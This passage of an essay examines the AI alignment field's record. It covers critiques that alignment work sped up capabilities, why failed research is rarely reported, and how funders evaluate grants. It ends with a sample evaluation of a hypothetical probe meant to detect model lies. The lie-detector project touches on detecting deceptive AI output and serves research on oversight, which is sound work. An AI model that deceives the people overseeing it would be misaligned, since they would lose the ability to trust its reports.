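His main example is ChatGPT. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop training based on human ratings of a model's answers. Some also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. According to the second post in *What just happened?*, ChatGPT used ideas from both projects and much of WebGPT's code, and its launch brought billions of dollars into AI.

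Paul Christiano, who worked on training models with human ratings, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained on ratings to one more than 100 times larger that had learned from examples. That result suggests training on ratings made models considerably more pleasant to use, though it can't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without that training.

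Ngo says researchers justified such work by arguing that unused opportunities, or "overhangs", build up and make later progress dangerously abrupt, so it is safer to use them now. He objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to accelerate and assumed that something else would slow progress later. The strongest candidate for what would slow it was a shortage of computing hardware, but he thinks the recent surge of investment has weakened that argument.

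He also blames a reluctance, which he shared, to criticise powerful people. He found that he had once voted strongly against a post about the community's failure to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Several readers of *What just happened?* question whether the outcome shows a mistake. One argues that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, and that drawing attention to advanced AI would inevitably make some people race to build it. If no realistic strategy would have produced a better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress, the bad outcome doesn't show that people chose badly. Another reader points out that MIRI, whose early thinking Ngo admires, had its own plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answers that MIRI's plan failed gracefully because it began with theory instead of large amounts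 of money and computing power.

Ngo thinks agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is the only part of alignment research he can reliably recommend. An early contributor to that field disagrees, saying they love the work but see little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building.

A more basic problem is that Ngo judges a loose community against a plan that no group was responsible for carrying out. He concedes that the plan doesn't seem to have guided MIRI much. Redwood could admit to missing a target it had announced, but nobody can do that for "the alignment community", a phrase one reader suggested dropping.

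Ngo wants people to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to consider how sincerely researchers take part when deciding whom to fund or work for. Groups could make those conversations easier by writing down, before they start work that might also make AI more capable, how much they expect it to advance alignment and capabilities, and what result would make them stop. A group that relies on an overhang argument could also name the shortage it expects to slow progress later, and the date by which the slowdown should be visible.

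## Why candid accounts of failed research are rare

Redwood admitted that its injury classifier had fallen well short of its goal, and Google DeepMind explained why it was moving away from sparse autoencoders. Few other alignment groups have done the same, though it is hard to say how few because unreported failures are difficult to count.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists about 70 agendas. As a rough comparison, there are seven easily found public accounts of technical work that its own researchers thought had failed or fallen short. They come from Redwood, Google DeepMind, Kantamneni's team, MIRI, Thomas Kwa's team, John Wentworth and Boris the Brave.

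This doesn't mean that a tenth of failures get reported. The list covers a single year, while the accounts go back to 2020, and many of the 70 agendas may be going well. Some of the accounts describe one project rather than an agenda, and two concern the same method. The list is also imperfect, since its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A commenter pointed out that one entry gave apparently invented titles to three real pieces of work and cited a critique that doesn't seem to exist.

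It would be better to compare the number of accounts with the number of agendas that ended. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, has five entries in its Graveyard, but some may be there only because people moved. For example, it lists David Krueger's lab at Cambridge there and his lab at Mila among the active groups. It gives no reasons for most of the Graveyard entries, so readers can't tell which ideas failed.

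### Null results in other sciences

Other fields have better figures because researchers can sometimes get a complete list of the studies conducted. TESS, a US programme, runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass a competitive review. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what became of 221 of these experiments.

About a fifth of the studies had null results, meaning the data did not support most or all of the hypotheses. Researchers wrote up only 35% of these, and journals published 20% of all the null studies. For studies with strong results, the figures were about 95% and 60%. Once written up, studies therefore had similar chances of publication, about 57% for null results and 63% for strong ones. Most of the gap in publication arose because researchers did not write up their null results. Poor quality is an unlikely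 explanation, since reviewers had approved every proposal and TESS requires adequate samples.

Registered reports provide more evidence of the missing results. For these, a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The difference is too large to ignore, though some of it could come from researchers using the new format for hypotheses they already doubted.

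Researchers' own accounts are more favorable. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* describes a survey of over 11,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature in late 2024. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% said they had shared them in some form, although only 30% had submitted them to a journal. This doesn't contradict Franco and colleagues' figures, because someone who mentioned one null result and never shared four others could count as having shared.

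The closest comparison with a failed agenda is a published finding that the researcher no longer believes. The Loss-of-Confidence Project began after the psychologist Dana Carney disowned her well-known finding about "power poses". *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports the project's survey of 316 scientists, 44% of whom had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. The project recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so its sample may overrepresent those who worry about this problem. Only 37% of respondents said they worked in a psychology department.

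Failed agendas could go unreported more often than these figures suggest, because admitting that three years of work led nowhere is harder than reporting one failed survey experiment. They could also go unreported less often, because alignment researchers can post on a forum without convincing an editor.

### Why researchers stay silent

Rohrer and colleagues asked the people who had kept their loss of confidence private to explain why. They could choose several reasons.

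| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Doubt was a much more common reason for not reporting failure than fear for one's reputation, and doubt is common among alignment researchers. MIRI didn't know whether its theory or its execution was at fault, and Redwood was unwilling to conclude that adversarial training doesn't work. Researchers in this position can always wait for one more experiment. A kill criterion helps because a team that misses a threshold it wrote down has something definite to report, even if it never learns the cause.

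Many researchers also lose interest in their null results. Franco and colleagues classified emails from 26 researchers who had not written up theirs. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, and nine had given priority to other projects. The other two later published papers that used smaller samples of easily recruited people and supported their original hypotheses. Readers of those papers may never learn that a better test had failed.

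Candid accounts are rare in alignment even though anyone can publish a blog post, so the time they take to write is probably a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of publishing. If two members of the probe team each spent a month on a full account, it would use about 2% of the project's 90 person-months. If the account then saved five other teams one person-month each, the field would gain three person-months, but the two writers would have spent a month on something that mostly helped other people. On Social Science Space, members of the Loss-of-Confidence Project describe self-correction as a collective action problem for similar reasons.

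Sometimes the people who know what happened have left. The 2024 Graveyard lists 14 people under "Old-school OpenAI", including both leaders of the Superalignment team. A new employer has little reason to pay for an account of work done elsewhere, and former staff may no longer have the data. But leaving can make people more willing to talk. David Matolcsi explained his doubts about ARC's agenda after working there. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a programmer's four unsuccessful years of trying to become an alignment researcher. Such accounts are valuable, but each gives only one person's view.

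Legal terms can prevent even former staff from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would remove them and release former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. Ordinary confidentiality rules still cover unpublished results. It's hard to tell how many retrospectives the non-criticism terms prevented. Jan Leike complained publicly in May 2024 about his team's shortage of computing power, but the people who later gave Fortune the details did so anonymously.

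MIRI decided to keep most of its research private partly because it feared spreading dangerous ideas. That fear is a better reason to withhold a method than to withhold the news that it failed, because a group could say which claim failed, and roughly how, without publishing anything that would help someone build a more capable AI. The fear is also a weak excuse for a group that publishes all its successes, since a method that was safe to describe when it seemed to work is still safe to describe after it fails.

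Two further explanations are plausible but have little direct evidence. The first is that alignment groups depend on a few funders. The 2024 survey names both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as backers of at least four groups, including Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. A group that disappoints one of these funders can't easily replace it. But a funder that expects most projects to fail shouldn't hold one failure against a group, and some funders may prefer candour. Funders could test this by comparing how often they renewed grants to teams that reported a failure and to similar teams that reported only progress.

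The other is recruitment, since a group that is hiring has reason not to advertise its failures. The programmer who left the field was careful not to put readers off, adding "you better stay" to his title and telling them not to abandon alignment research. Yet newcomers need these accounts most, because they won't remember what others tried before they joined. The Shallow Review's *Methodology* estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. If the number of researchers grows at that rate, at least 42% of them have joined in the past three years.

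### Does candour hurt researchers?

Researchers may fear the consequences of honesty more than they should. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, collected data from 281 published scientists and found that they overestimated how much a failed replication would damage their reputation. Admitting they were wrong about a finding that had failed to replicate was also less harmful than not admitting it.

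The evidence that researchers overestimated the damage to their reputations is indirect. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* describes a study in which researchers imagined a failed replication of either their own work or someone else's, and expected more reputational damage when the work was their own. The article also says that some other studies suggest these worries may be well founded.

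The comparison between admitting and not admitting an error also leaves out the situation most failed agendas are in, where nobody else has noticed the failure. The team can then stay silent, possibly without consequences, whereas an author whose finding another team has failed to replicate can only concede or resist.

Retractions give some idea of how much a formal correction harms a scientist. According to MIT Sloan's summary of research by Azoulay and Bonatti, when a scientist retracts a paper because of an honest mistake, citations of their earlier papers fall by 10%, and they fall further if the cause was misconduct. But 10% is also the average drop across all the retractions studied, including those for misconduct, so the drop after an honest mistake is probably smaller. A blog post about an unsuccessful project should do less harm still, because it doesn't withdraw anything.

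Public reactions to candour are often warm. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to submit signed statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes. In one statement, Tal Yarkoni called most of the conclusions of his brain-imaging paper "absurd on their face". Comments on the project were overwhelmingly positive, but it received only 13 statements. In its anonymous survey, about 12% of respondents, or 38 people, reported a case that would have qualified. Some potential contributors had presumably never heard of the project, but Rohrer and colleagues think the small number of statements also reflects a gap between what researchers admire and what they do.

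Readers have been kind to candid alignment researchers too. They praised Redwood's follow-up, and the programmer in Japan says that *I'm leaving AI alignment* is his most popular article on the forum LessWrong. In it, he admits to "dawdling", jumping between research areas, and chasing results before he had learned the basics of machine learning. Later that year he began coordinating applications for an alignment research camp, so the post evidently didn't make him an outcast. But before he wrote the post, he had lost his funding and two funds had rejected him.

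These cases may make candour look safer than it is, because the people who published chose to. Suppose that candour would harm 60 out of 100 researchers, and that most of them can guess which group they are in. If 5% of those 60 publish anyway, along with 30% of the other 40, readers will see 15 accounts, 12 of which (80%) did their authors no harm, even though candour would harm 60% of the researchers. Friendly comments also don't show whether an account affected its author's chances of getting a job or a grant.

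### What might make candid accounts more common

Registered reports have the most impressive numbers of any remedy, and they suit some alignment work. A journal could review the plan for the final test the probe team will run in month twelve and promise to publish the result, whether the probe catches 95% of lies or 40%. This would be harder for an agenda whose questions change every few months. Franco and colleagues add that plans and registries must be paired with incentives, because few null results ever reach a reviewer.

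Anthropic's archive of retired safety goals resembles a registered report in that the company decided to publish the results before it knew what they were, but no outsider reviewed the plan.

A new journal for negative results would probably do less, since researchers can already publish on forums and blogs. It might still help academics, who need publications that count towards a job. A bigger problem is that people don't find the accounts that already exist. Rohrer and colleagues found that researchers who went public mostly did so in later papers, conference talks or social media posts that had no direct link to the original article. They recommend linking the two. Redwood did this by adding a notice to its first post, which takes almost no effort. The Shallow Review could do the same for the whole field by giving each entry in its Graveyard one sentence on why the work stopped and a link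 to any longer account.

Publishing several accounts together may make people less nervous. The Loss-of-Confidence Project had six statements when it first closed to submissions, and received seven more after it posted a draft of its paper and reopened. The draft may have encouraged people by showing that others had gone first, or it may just have reached more people. Contributors also got a publication. The dialogue about Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI has a similar advantage, because his teammates could disagree with him in the same document.

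Anonymity works better for counting failures than for explaining them, because any account detailed enough to be useful would identify its authors to most of the field. A short, anonymous annual survey could ask alignment researchers whether they have lost confidence in an agenda they worked on, whether they have said so publicly, and if not, why. The answers would give a much better estimate of how rare candid accounts are than comparing seven posts with a list of 70 agendas.

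Writing up failed research takes time, and the most direct remedy is to pay researchers for that time. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who don't write up their results, but paying for the work seems kinder and may be easier to enforce. Open Philanthropy set a partial precedent when it compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the 2016 review. The probe project's funder could set aside funding for two of the 90 person-months for a closing report and release it only when the report is finished, including to anyone who has since changed jobs.

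A team that has to write a report can still write a vague one. The grant agreement should specify what the report must contain, including the date of the first result that should have worried the team. Published retrospectives tend to leave that date out. The funder should also agree at the start to publish the report whatever the outcome, so that the team can't decide later that the failure is too uninteresting or too uncertain to mention.

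## How funders check what became of past grants

In a closing report, the team tells the funder what it did with the grant. The funder also needs to know whether it was right to make the grant, which depends partly on things the team can't report, such as who else would have paid for the work.

Someone evaluating a grant a year or two later has to work out what it achieved, what would have happened without it, and whether the decision was sound given what the funder knew at the time. Suppose the probe team had a 70% chance of finding other money four months later. However well the probe works, the funder can then claim only a 30% chance that the grant made the project possible and a 70% chance that it brought the project forward by four months.

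Funders can also easily count the same credit twice. If two funders each pay half of a project that needed both, each can truthfully claim that the project would not have happened without its money. An evaluator can divide the credit with the Shapley value, which averages the difference each contributor makes over every order in which they could have joined, and so gives each funder half in this example.

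Someone who knows how a project ended will find it hard to judge the decision to fund it, because the project's weaknesses will look obvious in hindsight. It is fairer to show someone the original application and the funder's reasons, without the result, and ask whether they would have made the grant. The funder therefore has to record its reasons when it decides. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives some of the reasoning behind 21 grants worth $875,150. It also mentions that an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks, so an evaluator can allow for the sudden increase in available money.

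### The arithmetic of hits-based funding

Hits-based funding means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Open Philanthropy adopted this approach in 2016 and said it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It valued a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

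If each grant has a 10% chance of success, ten grants will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A funder would need to make 29 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Failures eventually count against a funder. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a funder's projects each have a 10% chance of success or each have a 2% chance. The table shows how a run of failures should shift those odds.

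| Failures in a row | Chance if 10% succeed | Chance if 2% succeed | Probability that this is the better funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 30% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 1% |

One failure barely matters, but thirty are strong evidence. Few alignment funders have thirty comparable grants that finished long enough ago to judge.

Successes also vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy supports hits-based giving with historical examples such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, but it concedes that famous successes may mislead. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out how often the approach succeeds. But if a success that large comes once in a hundred grants, a fund that makes 23 grants has a 79% chance of having none, even if it chooses well.

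### A review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supports speculative projects, many of them by individuals. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked at what had become of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee and contacted few people, because he wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time.

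| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. The outcomes of six others are unknown, so the share that did at least as well as expected could be as high as 74%. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

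The categories also compare results with expectations, which suits ordinary projects better than long shots. If everyone gave a project a 10% chance of success, its failure could be rated "as expected". A modest project could exceed expectations without achieving much.

Sempere published two of his individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His nine videos in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so some of the credit belongs to them, and nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to work on alignment.

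The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. The organiser said the money had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself. This is direct evidence about what would have happened without the grant, but it comes from the person who received the money.

Sempere showed the rest of his assessments to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful, but he otherwise kept them private. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks and that a public verdict could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. At first he had assumed that grantees with no visible results had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

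His clearest finding was that people did better when they had already done the kind of work they were applying to do. A funder that acted on this would probably have fewer failures, but it would also turn away newcomers who couldn't afford to work unpaid first.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they often attach forecasts to it, for example that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed these forecasts across all the organisation's causes. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been judged true or false.

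The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Events that staff thought 70–80% likely happened 69% of the time, and those they thought 80–90% likely happened 83% of the time. Staff seemed overconfident above 90%, where only five of eight events happened, but eight forecasts are too few to be sure.

The average Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Prieto splits the score into three parts:

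score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty was about 0.25, because roughly half of the events happened. Resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. That leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. So staff were well calibrated but not very good at telling which grants would meet their milestones. Prieto suggests this is because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and he doubts that spending longer would be worth it.

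The staff member who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could choose easy questions or interpret an ambiguous result generously. 45% of the forecasts that had come due had not been scored as true or false, often because staff scored a grant's forecasts only when they considered renewing it.

A more basic limitation is that a grantee can meet every milestone without making AI any safer, because the forecasts concern events such as the grantee hiring staff or the funder wanting to renew the grant. An internal document that Prieto quotes accepts this, and argues that a funder unable to measure its impact can at least check whether its predictions came true.

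The charity evaluator GiveWell has done a similar check. Of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. GiveWell considered its score reasonable but thought the exercise needed a lot of work before it would be really useful.

### What alignment funders had published by 2026

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still has the 2022 study on its website, but a newer public review of its AI grants is hard to find. It has reported early results from a fund for effective giving and careers, which made over 60 grants. For that fund, it could count the hundreds of millions of dollars that grantees had moved to charities, but alignment has no equivalent total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large backer of alignment work, doesn't seem to have published a review of its grants.

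Manifund has published more about individual grants. Its regranting programme gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute as they see fit. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund employee Richardson (2025) praised three grants and called three others poor fits for the programme, though he described his opinions as low-confidence. He mostly judged the grants by whether the recipient needed Manifund's money. He liked the $143,200 grant to the researchers who founded Timaeus, an interpretability group, because it was their first funding. He was less keen on the $100,000 grant to SaferAI, a policy group, partly because it already had other funders.

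Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists only successes and argues that a few are enough to justify a hits-based programme. This is partly right, since one great success can make up for many failures, but readers need to know that the success was real and that the grant caused it.

Manifund's main example is Timaeus, which later merged into a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits 20% of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus and compares that with the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. This 53-fold return would turn Manifund's $143,000 into $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting.

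The conclusion depends on giving Timaeus 20% of the credit. If it deserves less than about 14%, the grant no longer covers the whole programme. In a startup, later investors would also have diluted the early investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself as new shares in each of the three following years, the $7.6 million would shrink to $3.9 million.

Even a correct figure would show only that Timaeus became good at attracting money. Judging Manifund's grant by that figure means treating Coefficient Giving's decision as proof that Manifund's was right, although nobody yet knows what the $160 million will achieve. And Richardson had thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, in which case Manifund's grant mainly helped it start a few months sooner.

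The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is too new to have many results. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026, chosen from over 800 applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires grantees to report on milestones before each monthly payment. They also submit a final report, which the Alignment Project's own team checks against the agreed outcomes. The guidance doesn't mention publishing these reports or asking what would have happened without the grants.

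The institute is unusually well placed to find out, because it shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. It could follow the other 41 and see how many went ahead with other money. The rejected proposals were probably weaker on average, so the fairest comparison would be between those that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed. The institute also has time to use what it learns, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

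### Who can do the evaluating

The people who understand a grant best often know the people who received it. Sempere left out five grants because of conflicts of interest. They were worth $195,000, almost a fifth of the money in the two rounds. Open Philanthropy has said that its programme officers are sometimes friends with their grantees and advisers. It thought it would miss out on some of its best ideas if it avoided such ties completely, so it has staff disclose them to decision-makers instead. In 2017 it stopped writing publicly about these ties, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how independent its judgements are.

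Some results are confidential. Manifund's programme paid $200,000 towards a new AI benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, but Richardson had so little information about it that he couldn't tell whether it would speed up AI development. A funder can require grantees to show confidential results to one evaluator, who publishes only a verdict.

Evaluation also takes time, and few people are paid to do it. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his. Spending 20 hours on each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants would take 7.5 person-months. Reviewers could instead spend two hours on every grant, then 20 hours each on the five that look most successful and ten others chosen at random, which would take 2.6 person-months. The random ten would show how typical grants turned out, and the top five deserve a closer look because they may account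 for most of the value.

### Does public grading help?

Manifund (2025) argues that public records help grantees raise money and show the field what kinds of work funders respect. It gives Timaeus as an example, since favourable public comments probably helped the group get a grant from SFF. But a public record can also hurt grantees whose work fails, especially a single researcher, who has no organisation to share the blame.

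Public verdicts can also come too early. Richardson criticised a $250,000 grant that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had made from his Manifund budget to his own organisation's new publication. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a few weeks old, and that his earlier grant for a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models would be a fairer example. His objection was published beside the criticism, so readers could judge both. A year later, Manifund listed the earlier grant among its greatest successes.

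Funders, like applicants, may become cautious. Open Philanthropy worried that its staff would avoid good grants that were hard to defend in public, so it had other people write the public explanations after the decision.

Caution can make a funder's record look better even as its grants achieve less. Suppose that 100 ambitious projects each have a 10% chance of a success worth 20. On average, ten succeed, for a total value of 200. Now suppose public grading leads half of the applicants to propose safe projects instead, each with a 60% chance of a success worth 2. Successes rise to 35 on average, but their total value falls to 160. To make up the loss, grading would have to improve the choice of ambitious projects enough that 14% of them succeeded instead of 10%.

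Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A funder could tell a random half of the researchers it invites to apply that it will publish a verdict on their grants, then have judges rate how ambitious the proposals are without knowing which half each came from. Until someone does this, it seems sensible for funders to publish totals for all grants, along with verdicts on their own decisions, and to name researchers only if they agree.

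### The probe grant, eighteen months later

The outside researcher can't evaluate the probe grant because she made some of the decisions under review. The funder hires someone else to complete this form in month 36. A second reader sees only the original application.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | A researcher with no ties to the team or the funder; 20 hours, plus 3 for the second reader |
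| Grant | 90 person-months for a general lie detector |
| Forecasts from month one | The probe reaches its target: 20% (no). An auditor uses it by month thirty-six: 25% (no). Another group uses the team's data by then: 60% (yes). Brier score 0.09, from too few forecasts to mean much |
| What did it achieve? | The probe caught 71% of lies, against a target of 95%. Two other groups use the team's set of checked lies, and one estimates that it saved them two months |
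| What would have happened without it? | The team had no other offer. A rejected applicant from the same round released a similar set of lies a year later, so the grant probably made such data available a year sooner |
| Was it right to fund the project? | Yes. The second reader, who didn't know the result, gave it a 15% chance and would have funded it |
| Was it right to continue at month six? | Probably not. Two failed forecasts had cut the chance that the central claim was true to 10%, below the 15% chance of success needed to justify another stage |
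| Was it right to continue at month twelve? | Yes under the agreed rule, since 63% beat the pass mark of 60%. But the funder should have insisted on the test a critic had proposed in month eleven |
| Are the follow-up actions finished? | Two of three. The funder still hasn't changed its standard contract |
| What should change? | Before paying for a second stage, ask for the best score the method could reach with labelled data from the new topic |
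| Team's reply | The leader accepts the verdict on month six but thinks the form undervalues the data |
| What will the funder publish? | The whole form, without the researchers' names or the interview notes |
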